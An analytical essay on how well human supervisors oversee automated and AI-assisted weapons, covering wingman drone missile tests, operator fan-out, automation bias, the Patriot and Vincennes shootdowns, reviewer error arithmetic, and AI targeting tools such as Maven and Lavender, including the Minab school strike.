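Both types have now fired a missile. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. According to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*, the drone's software found the target, locked on and worked out how to intercept it. A supervisor on the ground then gave the order to fire, and the software released the missile. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that a YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from an internal weapons bay in November.

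Both missiles were real, but their targets were simulated. The tests therefore showed that the aircraft could release a missile safely on command. They did not test whether the software could tell an enemy fighter from an airliner.

Officials describe the division of authority slightly differently. *Air Force Fires AIM-120 From YFQ-44A in Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program Milestone* (Bennet, 2026) quotes General Dale White as saying that the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Programme officials in the same article emphasise that the aircraft is not designed to fire on its own and that a human operator keeps command throughout. The two statements are compatible if a person approves each shot and the software does the rest. But "parameters" could also mean an area and a type of target that the pilot sets in advance, in which case the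 drone would choose its own targets.

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapon release, although New Atlas writes that US protocol forbids it. Human approval of each shot is a choice made for this programme, and the Air Force could change it without redesigning the aircraft.

FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an Australian drone, needed only four commands from people for its first air-to-air missile firing. That may be enough if one of the commands is an informed decision to attack a particular aircraft, but even ten times as many would be too few if they all concerned speed and heading.

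### Lost links and a crash

An enemy will try to jam the link between the fighter and its drones. The Air Force's public descriptions of the CCA tests do not cover what the drones would do if it succeeded. If the link is lost, Directive 3000.09 bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from selecting and attacking targets that no operator has chosen. The drone could still fly home, circle at an agreed place until the link returns, or keep its radar on to help the fighter.

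A harder case is when the link fails just after a pilot has approved a shot. The drone may need another minute to get into range, and by then a friendly aircraft may have flown in front of the target. One solution is for each approval to expire, say after 20 seconds, unless the pilot renews it. The drone would lose some good shots, but if approvals never expired, the pilot would be responsible for an attack that nobody could call off.

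The programme's one serious accident was on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff, injuring nobody. Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, reports that General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot error involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new high-performance design. Flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes.

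A supervisor could probably have done little in the seconds after takeoff. A safety monitor might have helped, but only if it did not rely on the same wrong weight and balance figures. Hobbs and Li similarly point out that most aircraft carry three or four copies of critical equipment and compare their outputs, but that this redundancy protects poorly against a design error every copy shares.

The drones have since begun to fly in more realistic conditions. In a July exercise in Nevada, YFQ-44As flew alongside crewed aircraft while operational testers collected data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, describes plans for both types to join Emerald Flag, a much bigger exercise that Airforce Technology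 places in December. Emerald Flag should test supervision better than a flight with one fighter and one drone.

### How many drones one pilot can direct

Fan-out is the number of similar vehicles that one person can direct. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains the usual formula, which uses two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to deal with the vehicle.

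fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Suppose a drone can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the pilot's time. During those 60 seconds the pilot can deal with three other drones, so the fan-out is four. In combat the situation changes faster, so the same drone may need new instructions after only 20 seconds. The pilot then has time for just one other drone, and the fan-out falls to two.

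Even these numbers are too high, because the formula assumes that the drones need attention one after another at regular intervals. In practice, several drones sometimes need attention at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn physical tasks, estimates that ten of its robots would take up 8.5 to 31 percent of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

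The next table uses a standard queueing model to show how much this matters. In the model, neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages, and the pilot attends to the drones in the order they need help.

| Average neglect time | Drones | Share of time the pilot is busy with them | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 2 | 47% | 5 s |
| 60 s | 3 | 65% | 12 s |
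| 60 s | 4 | 79% | 21 s |
| 20 s | 2 | 80% | 10 s |
| 20 s | 3 | 94% | 24 s |
| 20 s | 4 | 98% | 41 s |

With four drones on a quiet flight, the pilot is idle a fifth of the time, yet a drone that needs help still waits 21 seconds on average. If a fight then starts, the wait rises to 41 seconds, about twice as long as a drone can be left alone. Planners should therefore choose a number of drones the pilot can handle during the worst part of the mission, or have the pilot send some home before the fighting starts.

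Switching between drones also takes time. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising fleets of inspection drones, allowed five seconds for a pilot to grasp a drone's situation before taking manual control. Adding five seconds to each interaction in the example reduces the fan-out from 4 to 3.4 on a quiet flight and from 2 to 1.8 in combat. Rounded down to whole drones, the pilot can direct three on a quiet flight and one in combat.

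A fighter pilot must also fly an aircraft. If that takes half the pilot's attention, the original limits of four and two drop to two and one, before allowing for waiting or switching. Fatigue makes supervision harder still. In the experiment reported in *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions.

Measured fan-out varies widely with the task, and neither study described here involved dogfights. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 1.66 in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, which rose to 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. Because each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to one divided by the fan-out, planning reduced that share from 60 to 43 percent. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier research by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots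 levelled off at about eight.

New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* reports a plan to pair 1,000 CCAs with 500 crewed fighters, two drones per fighter. Two is the limit the simple formula gives for combat, and it leaves no room for queues, switching or the pilot's own flying. The plan may still work if the drones can operate alone for longer than 20 seconds, or if a second crew member or someone on the ground takes on some of the work.

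A pilot can also save time by giving several drones a single order. If one 20-second command sends four drones to the same patrol area, each drone takes up only five seconds of the pilot's time. However, a mistake in that command will misdirect all four.

Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone may follow a patrol route for ten minutes without help, but when searching for targets, it could lock onto the wrong aircraft within seconds. A company could truthfully advertise a high fan-out based on the ten minutes. For a supervisor who has to prevent wrongful attacks, fan-out has to be calculated from those few seconds and may be barely above one.

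### From flight safety to target choice

Several of these methods transfer well to weapons. A simple monitor can stop a drone from leaving its assigned area, attacking after a deadline or firing towards a known friendly position, however complicated the targeting software becomes. Designers can have the weapon respond to trouble in one predictable way that every operator has practised. They can also minimise unnecessary alarms, because supervisors who receive too many will start to ignore them or turn them off, as pilots would have done with Auto GCAS.

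The success of Auto GCAS itself is much harder to repeat in targeting. Auto GCAS avoids terrain, which is mapped and does not move, while targeting software faces adversaries who may try to deceive it. Whether a vehicle is a lawful target can depend on who is inside and what they are about to do, and no database contains that information. Auto GCAS can also use the laws of motion to calculate when an aircraft has almost run out of room to recover, but no comparable calculation gives the last moment at which a strike on the wrong house can be prevented.

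When Auto GCAS makes a wrong recovery, a conscious pilot notices almost at once and can cancel it. People in a house attacked by mistake have no override, and the operator may never learn of the error. Climbing away from the ground is nearly always safe, but holding fire, though safe for a drone hunting tanks, could be fatal for a ship with a missile approaching. Weapon designers therefore have to choose a default response for each mission and, in doing so, decide whose safety comes first.

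Human judgment is also an imperfect standard for choosing targets. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near Iran, and Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, reports that another American fighter is believed to have shot it down. If so, a trained crew or the systems they relied on failed to recognise an aircraft from their own side. An automatic check for friendly aircraft could help prevent such accidents. It would be one of the easier monitors to build, because friendly aircraft can carry equipment that identifies them, which civilians on the ground do not have.

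## How human supervisors fail

Experiments and accidents suggest that many supervisors catch far fewer than 90% of a machine's mistakes, and that some add mistakes of their own. Psychologists have found several causes, which call for different remedies.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite evidence against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine gave no warning.

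*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced an engine fire in a flight simulator. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made that mistake.

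Jovchevski and colleagues separate people who never look at contrary evidence from those who see it and defer to the machine anyway. The first group may only be saving effort, and a better display could help them. The second group trust the machine more than they should, so showing them the evidence may do little. Managers at Britain's Post Office kept trusting a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches.

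Complacency develops more slowly. After months without a fault, people check less because it seems pointless. If a program makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations and an officer reviews 50 a day, the officer will see a mistake about once every 20 working days. Even senior people who know a system well can become complacent. According to Kahn and colleagues, Tesla's president admitted in 2016 that he had driven past his exits on Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

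John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for over 35 years, thinks it is unrealistic to demand sustained vigilance. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he quotes a general who described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Lost awareness and fading skill

Situation awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who steer an aircraft or track targets by hand build this picture as they work, but someone who only monitors a computer may have to build it from nothing when the computer fails. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft. So many alerts went off at once that the pilots had great difficulty working out what was happening, and the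 aircraft crashed into the Atlantic.

Skills also fade without practice. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had atrophied.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why these problems tend to occur together. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The leftover tasks are often the hardest, because they arise in situations nobody foresaw, so the operator has to handle the most difficult cases with the least practice. Better automation makes this worse because the operator takes over less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems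 may need the greatest investment in training. According to Hawley, the Army instead cut training and put less experienced people in Patriot crews after the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Rejecting good advice

People often lose confidence in a machine after its first mistake, and this reaction can also go too far. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues explain that people may ignore a program even when it clearly performs better than they do.

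*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots must resist the temptation to take the controls while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. They have to keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the right angle for the climb, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely.

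### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

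The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a fault, probably a power failure, in the equipment that should have answered a coded radio query and identified the aircraft as friendly. The crew had no warning of the fault.

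As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification query and got no reply. They had not loaded the codes for a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence.

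The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little emphasis on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

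This is a standard example of automation bias, but the label fits imperfectly because automation bias requires evidence against the machine's output, and this crew seems to have had little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite findings that operators had noticed errors on some displays, which should have made them warier, but waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been correct.

An attempt to prevent another accident led to the second shootdown. According to Hawley, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic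 mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, detected no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. The computer's false track started the sequence, but the fatal human mistake was failing to realise what the system would do next. A warning that "ready" meant "fire" would probably have prevented the firing, while more scepticism about radar tracks might not have.

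The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units in the region, units could have observed friendly aircraft over two million times. Even one misclassification in a million would produce two or three errors. Rules suited to a massive missile attack were therefore dangerous when so many friendly aircraft were flying.

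### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighter jets. The ship shot the airliner down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles.

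The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down the airliner, had reason to expect an attack because intelligence had warned of one around the 4 July holiday and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

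A sailor queried the new contact and picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s used. The airliner was not sending that code. The reply may have come from another plane, because the sailor had set the equipment to listen for replies from the area around the airfield, and this setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. The sailor announced that the contact was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room disputed the identification.

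The aircraft flew towards the ship at five or six miles a minute and did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was 12 to 15 miles away, another crew member began reporting that it was descending, although it was climbing. Three others also believed it was descending, though they may not have concluded this independently. The captain decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of descent.

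The Aegis sensor data were accurate. Kahn and colleagues write that the system also identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to Crowe's review, Aegis could not recognise aircraft types and left that judgment to people. The crew's error was therefore to misread or misreport a correct altitude during a gunfight, rather than to reject a correct identification.

The display did little to help the officers. Crowe suggested showing on the large shared screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and putting the most important data there so that they would not have to keep looking from one display to another.

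Crowe thought that neither mistake was decisive. In his view, the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 report, and an aircraft at the airliner's true height could still have attacked. But Crowe was not impartial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and the investigation found both claims false. If he was right that correct information would have changed nothing, requiring the captain's approval did little to protect any airliner that took that route and did not answer the radio.

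### How the Army and Navy set up similar machines

Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things, including firing without human input, but the US Army used Patriot differently from how the US Navy used Aegis. The table draws on Kahn and colleagues and on Hawley's accounts.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation to the computer | Few points in automatic mode at which crews can influence a decision | Separate rules for querying, identifying, discarding false tracks and firing, which crews can switch on one by one |
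| Usual practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | People make the decisions, and several sailors may work on identifying one track |
| Training | Short, with rote drills and an emphasis on trusting the system | Warnings that identification equipment may malfunction |
| Fatal error | Crews fired on aircraft after the computer misclassified them | The crew fired on an airliner that the sensors had tracked correctly |

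The Navy's arrangement seems better in principle because crews can delegate routine work without delegating the decision to fire. But a service can rely heavily on human judgment and still kill hundreds of people by mistake, as happened with the Vincennes.

Two or three accidents cannot show which approach is safer. The ships and batteries faced different threats 15 years apart, and the Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so its warnings may reflect lessons from the Vincennes. The manual also requires crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they get no correct identification reply. Both services therefore treated a missing reply as a sign of hostility. This is weak evidence where almost every aircraft is friendly or civilian, because radios and identification equipment sometimes fail.

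### Horowitz and Kahn's experiment

Accident reports cannot show how often people follow bad advice, because nobody investigates the cases where it did no harm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary.

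Participants began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and with feedback on whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and the aircraft's distinguishing features were partly or fully hidden. After answering, all but a control group received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Chance determined which adviser a participant got and whether the suggestion was right.

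Participants who received a suggestion changed their answer 23 percent of the time, and did so more often when the adviser had been extensively tested. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured how familiar participants were with AI, what they knew about it and whether they had used it. The next table gives the estimated chance that a participant would switch after advice from the AI.

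| Measure | Lowest score | Peak, at a middling score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI were thus the most willing to follow it. On the combined measure, they switched five percentage points more often than the least informed, or one extra switch in every 20 decisions. The drop among the most informed is larger but based on few people, since only 25 participants got both knowledge questions fully right. The experiment also did not teach anyone about AI, so some other difference between the groups could explain the pattern.

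Switching is also not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Those who got every practice round right switched about 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Among people with low practice scores, the share of switches that fixed a mistake, instead of spoiling a correct answer, rose with their background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70.

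Horowitz and Kahn argue that civilians are reasonable stand-ins because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to approach this task differently. That is plausible for the general tendency to trust AI but much less so for the percentages, because trained operators should do far better than chance without help, and they work under orders, with colleagues and on long shifts. But training may not remove the bias. Most of the pilots in the engine-fire experiment followed the bad advice, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

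Newer experiments, including the US Air Force's DASH trials of 2025 and 2026, have used military crews, but the results officials announced mainly concern speed and plan quality. To measure how well crews supervise, the organisers would have to count how often they accepted a plan with a hidden fault, such as using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, and how often they rejected a good one.

### When a reviewer adds almost nothing

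Suppose a program recommends 1,000 strikes and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 40 percent of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 2 percent of the correct ones. The reviewer therefore stops 20 wrong strikes, misses 30, and rejects 19 of the 950 correct recommendations. Together, the program and reviewer make 49 mistakes, compared with 50 for the program alone.

In general, if the program's error rate is *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct outputs:

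team error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The reviewer reduces the total only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. Here *c*/*w* is 20 and the threshold is 19, so the reviewer barely helps.

The next table shows what happens if the team halves one kind of failure at a time.

| Change | Program alone | Program and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Reviewer misses half as many errors (catches 70%) | 5.0% | 3.4% |
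| Reviewer wrongly overrules half as often (1%) | 5.0% | 3.95% |
| Program makes half as many errors (2.5%) | 2.5% | 3.45% |

With a reviewer in place, catching more errors lowers the total error rate most, slightly more than improving the program does. But reducing wrongful overruling by one percentage point has the same effect as raising the catch rate by 19 points, so it may be easier to achieve. The last row weakens the case for human review, because the same reviewer makes the total worse once the program improves. Removing the reviewer at that point would give the lowest error rate in the table.

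That conclusion holds only if all mistakes are equally bad. The original reviewer cuts wrongful strikes from 50 to 30 but adds 19 missed opportunities. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed opportunity, the reviewer reduces total harm by 36 percent. On a ship under missile attack, where failing to fire may be ten times as bad as firing at nothing, the same reviewer more than quadruples total harm.

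### Evidence for the remedies

Simply telling reviewers to be more suspicious can backfire. If a warning raises the share of errors a reviewer catches from 40 to 70 percent but also makes the reviewer reject 5 percent of good recommendations, the team's error rate rises from 4.9 to 6.25 percent. Good training has to make reviewers better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

The Army's experience suggests that modest changes to training are not enough. After 2003, it added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's labels. But according to Hawley, it did not make the training much longer, and people still left their crews before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making similar mistakes, particularly when something unexpected happened. Hawley recommended longer practice on difficult cases, but the Army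 had not adopted this by 2017, so its experience provides little evidence of how well it would work. A short introduction to AI may even be counterproductive if it leaves people at the peak of Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

Display design has stronger experimental support. In the engine-fire study, pilots with the traditional checklist were far less likely to shut down the wrong engine. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite research that found stronger automation bias when a system recommended a specific action than when it only helped people analyse the situation. A targeting program could therefore have an analyst judge the picture before it displays its own label. Adding more alarms is a poor substitute, as Air France 447 showed. Tesla added alerts to its driving software in a recall of two million cars in December 2023, and regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

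Developers have to design good displays early. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames many military software accidents on a development process that consults operators only after designers have settled the main features. The Army fielded one early Patriot interface even though user tests had shown that it was prone to error. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, similarly argues that designers largely determine the conditions for oversight before a weapon enters service, and it recommends certification before the government awards a contract. These explanations of past failures are persuasive, but neither paper includes a controlled test of a better process.

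Planting test errors would show how many errors supervisors catch. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of bags. To measure a catch rate of about 40 percent to within ten points, testers need to test a reviewer on roughly 92 errors. The reviewer would have to check about 1,840 real outputs to meet that many if the program errs 5 percent of the time, and about 92,000 if it errs once in 1,000 times. Planting the errors is much quicker and gives a bored reviewer something to find. Testers should also count how many good outputs the reviewer rejects. A live weapon would need a lock that stops it from attacking a planted target. The argument for planting errors is mostly statistical, and armed forces would still have to check that reviewers do not learn to recognise the fakes.

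A second reviewer can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how the two reviewers' decisions are combined. Suppose two people in the earlier example work independently, and each catches 40 percent of errors and wrongly overrules 2 percent of good outputs. If either can overrule the program, the team's error rate rises to 5.6 percent. If both must agree to overrule it, the rate falls to 4.2 percent. Sending only the first reviewer's rejections, 39 per 1,000 outputs, to a more experienced colleague works better. If that person judges 90 percent of them correctly, the rate falls to 3.4 percent with very little extra work.

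These figures assume independent judgments, and the Vincennes crew's judgments may not have been independent once someone had announced an F-14. A second look also takes time. After the F/A-18 shootdown, Patriot units could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for permission, and that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

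More time might have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have corrected itself. Jovchevski and colleagues propose software that slows people down by prompting them to reflect on a recommendation or giving them reasons to doubt it. This suits a staff choosing tomorrow's targets better than a crew with a minute to act. The staff may have hours for such checks, unless its commanders use the targeting software's speed to demand more targets. Crews under fire can gain time only through decisions that others make beforehand. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and Crowe noted that Aegis loses much of its advantage in warning time when a ship operates close to an airfield.

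## Supervising AI in targeting and command staffs

Unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, a staff planning an air campaign sets much of its own pace. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, including a primary school. Several people had reviewed that target before the launch, so requiring human approval was not enough to prevent the mistake.

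### How Maven proposes and ranks targets

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned those strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning it proposes targets and plans for people to accept or reject. According to a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), it combines more than 150 data inputs. Military Times reports that Maven classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages, while Claude, an Anthropic language model that runs inside Maven, ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

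Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and targeteers (who develop targets and match weapons to them) traditionally share the job of checking a target. The table lists what they would need to check at each step.

| Step | What Maven does | What staff need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Merges satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and existing records | How old each item is, and what is missing |
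| Identifying | Labels each object | Whether recent evidence supports the label |
| Ranking | Puts the targets in order of importance | Whether the target is worth attacking now |
| Planning | Recommends weapons and assembles strike packages | Who is nearby, and whether another weapon or time would harm fewer people |
| Legal review | Drafts a justification | Whether the facts in the draft are true |
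| Approval | Presents the plan to a commander | Whether anyone did the earlier checks |

The legal draft needs particular care. If a record wrongly lists a building as a naval headquarters, a language model can write a well-reasoned argument for attacking it, and a lawyer who checks only the reasoning will miss the error.

Accounts differ on how much of the first day's target list came from the software. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, from The Decoder, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, while Military Times says Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates. Neither makes clear whether the software found new targets or mostly sorted old ones. Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said the software identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command,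 said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express.

In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly rated people instead of places. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender was trained on data about known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones could raise the score. At one stage the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected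 militants.

Officers told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then approved general use of the list. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were not militants, although the army did not attack everyone on the list. Those listed by mistake reportedly included police officers, civil-defence workers and people who shared a militant's name or nickname.

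A check of the target's sex can catch only a few of these errors, because it misses every man listed by mistake, such as one who shares a militant's nickname. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 names are wrong and 20 of those belong to women. The reviewer removes the 20, which leaves 80 wrong names among 980, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 8.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

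Both descriptions could apply to the same software, because a cross-referencing database becomes a target list if hurried officers treat it as one. The main dispute is about what the officers did. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and their account of the 20-second reviews may not hold for every unit, but the army has not published records of how long reviews took or how many names reviewers rejected. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Lavender among systems that use AI to draw inferences about people or objects. The organisation has separately documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

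### The strike on the school at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission also gives more than 150 dead, including about 120 children (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026), although other outlets give 168 as the Iranian figure for all deaths. The law professor Crootof (2026) gives a figure of at least 175. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist as saying that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed any count.

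Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from anonymous officials who described an unfinished or unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. They said they could not share everything.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. An Amnesty International analysis, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school also had its own website.

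An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets, so the site kept its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

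Targeting officials also used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times finding cited in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. An image taken seven years before the strike would date from early 2019, but the painted walls and soccer pitch were visible by 2018. Either the imagery was somewhat older than reported, or it showed the changed site and nobody looked closely.

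### Why the reviewers missed it

The administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. According to The New Indian Express, negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, which left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The site then passed through the remaining human reviews, and confidence in the label stayed high throughout.

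Adding reviewers helps only if they have different information. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50 percent chance of noticing a wrong label. If they judge independently, all five will miss it about 3 percent of the time. If the last four trust the first reviewer's approval, all five will miss it half the time.

Military doctrine includes a procedure called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command used it before the attack. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined so much as a career over two decades of counterterrorism that in 2017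 he could barely find people for the work.

Staff cuts weakened another possible check. After a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Allam reports in *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* that around 200 people were assigned to this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of the teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten members to one.

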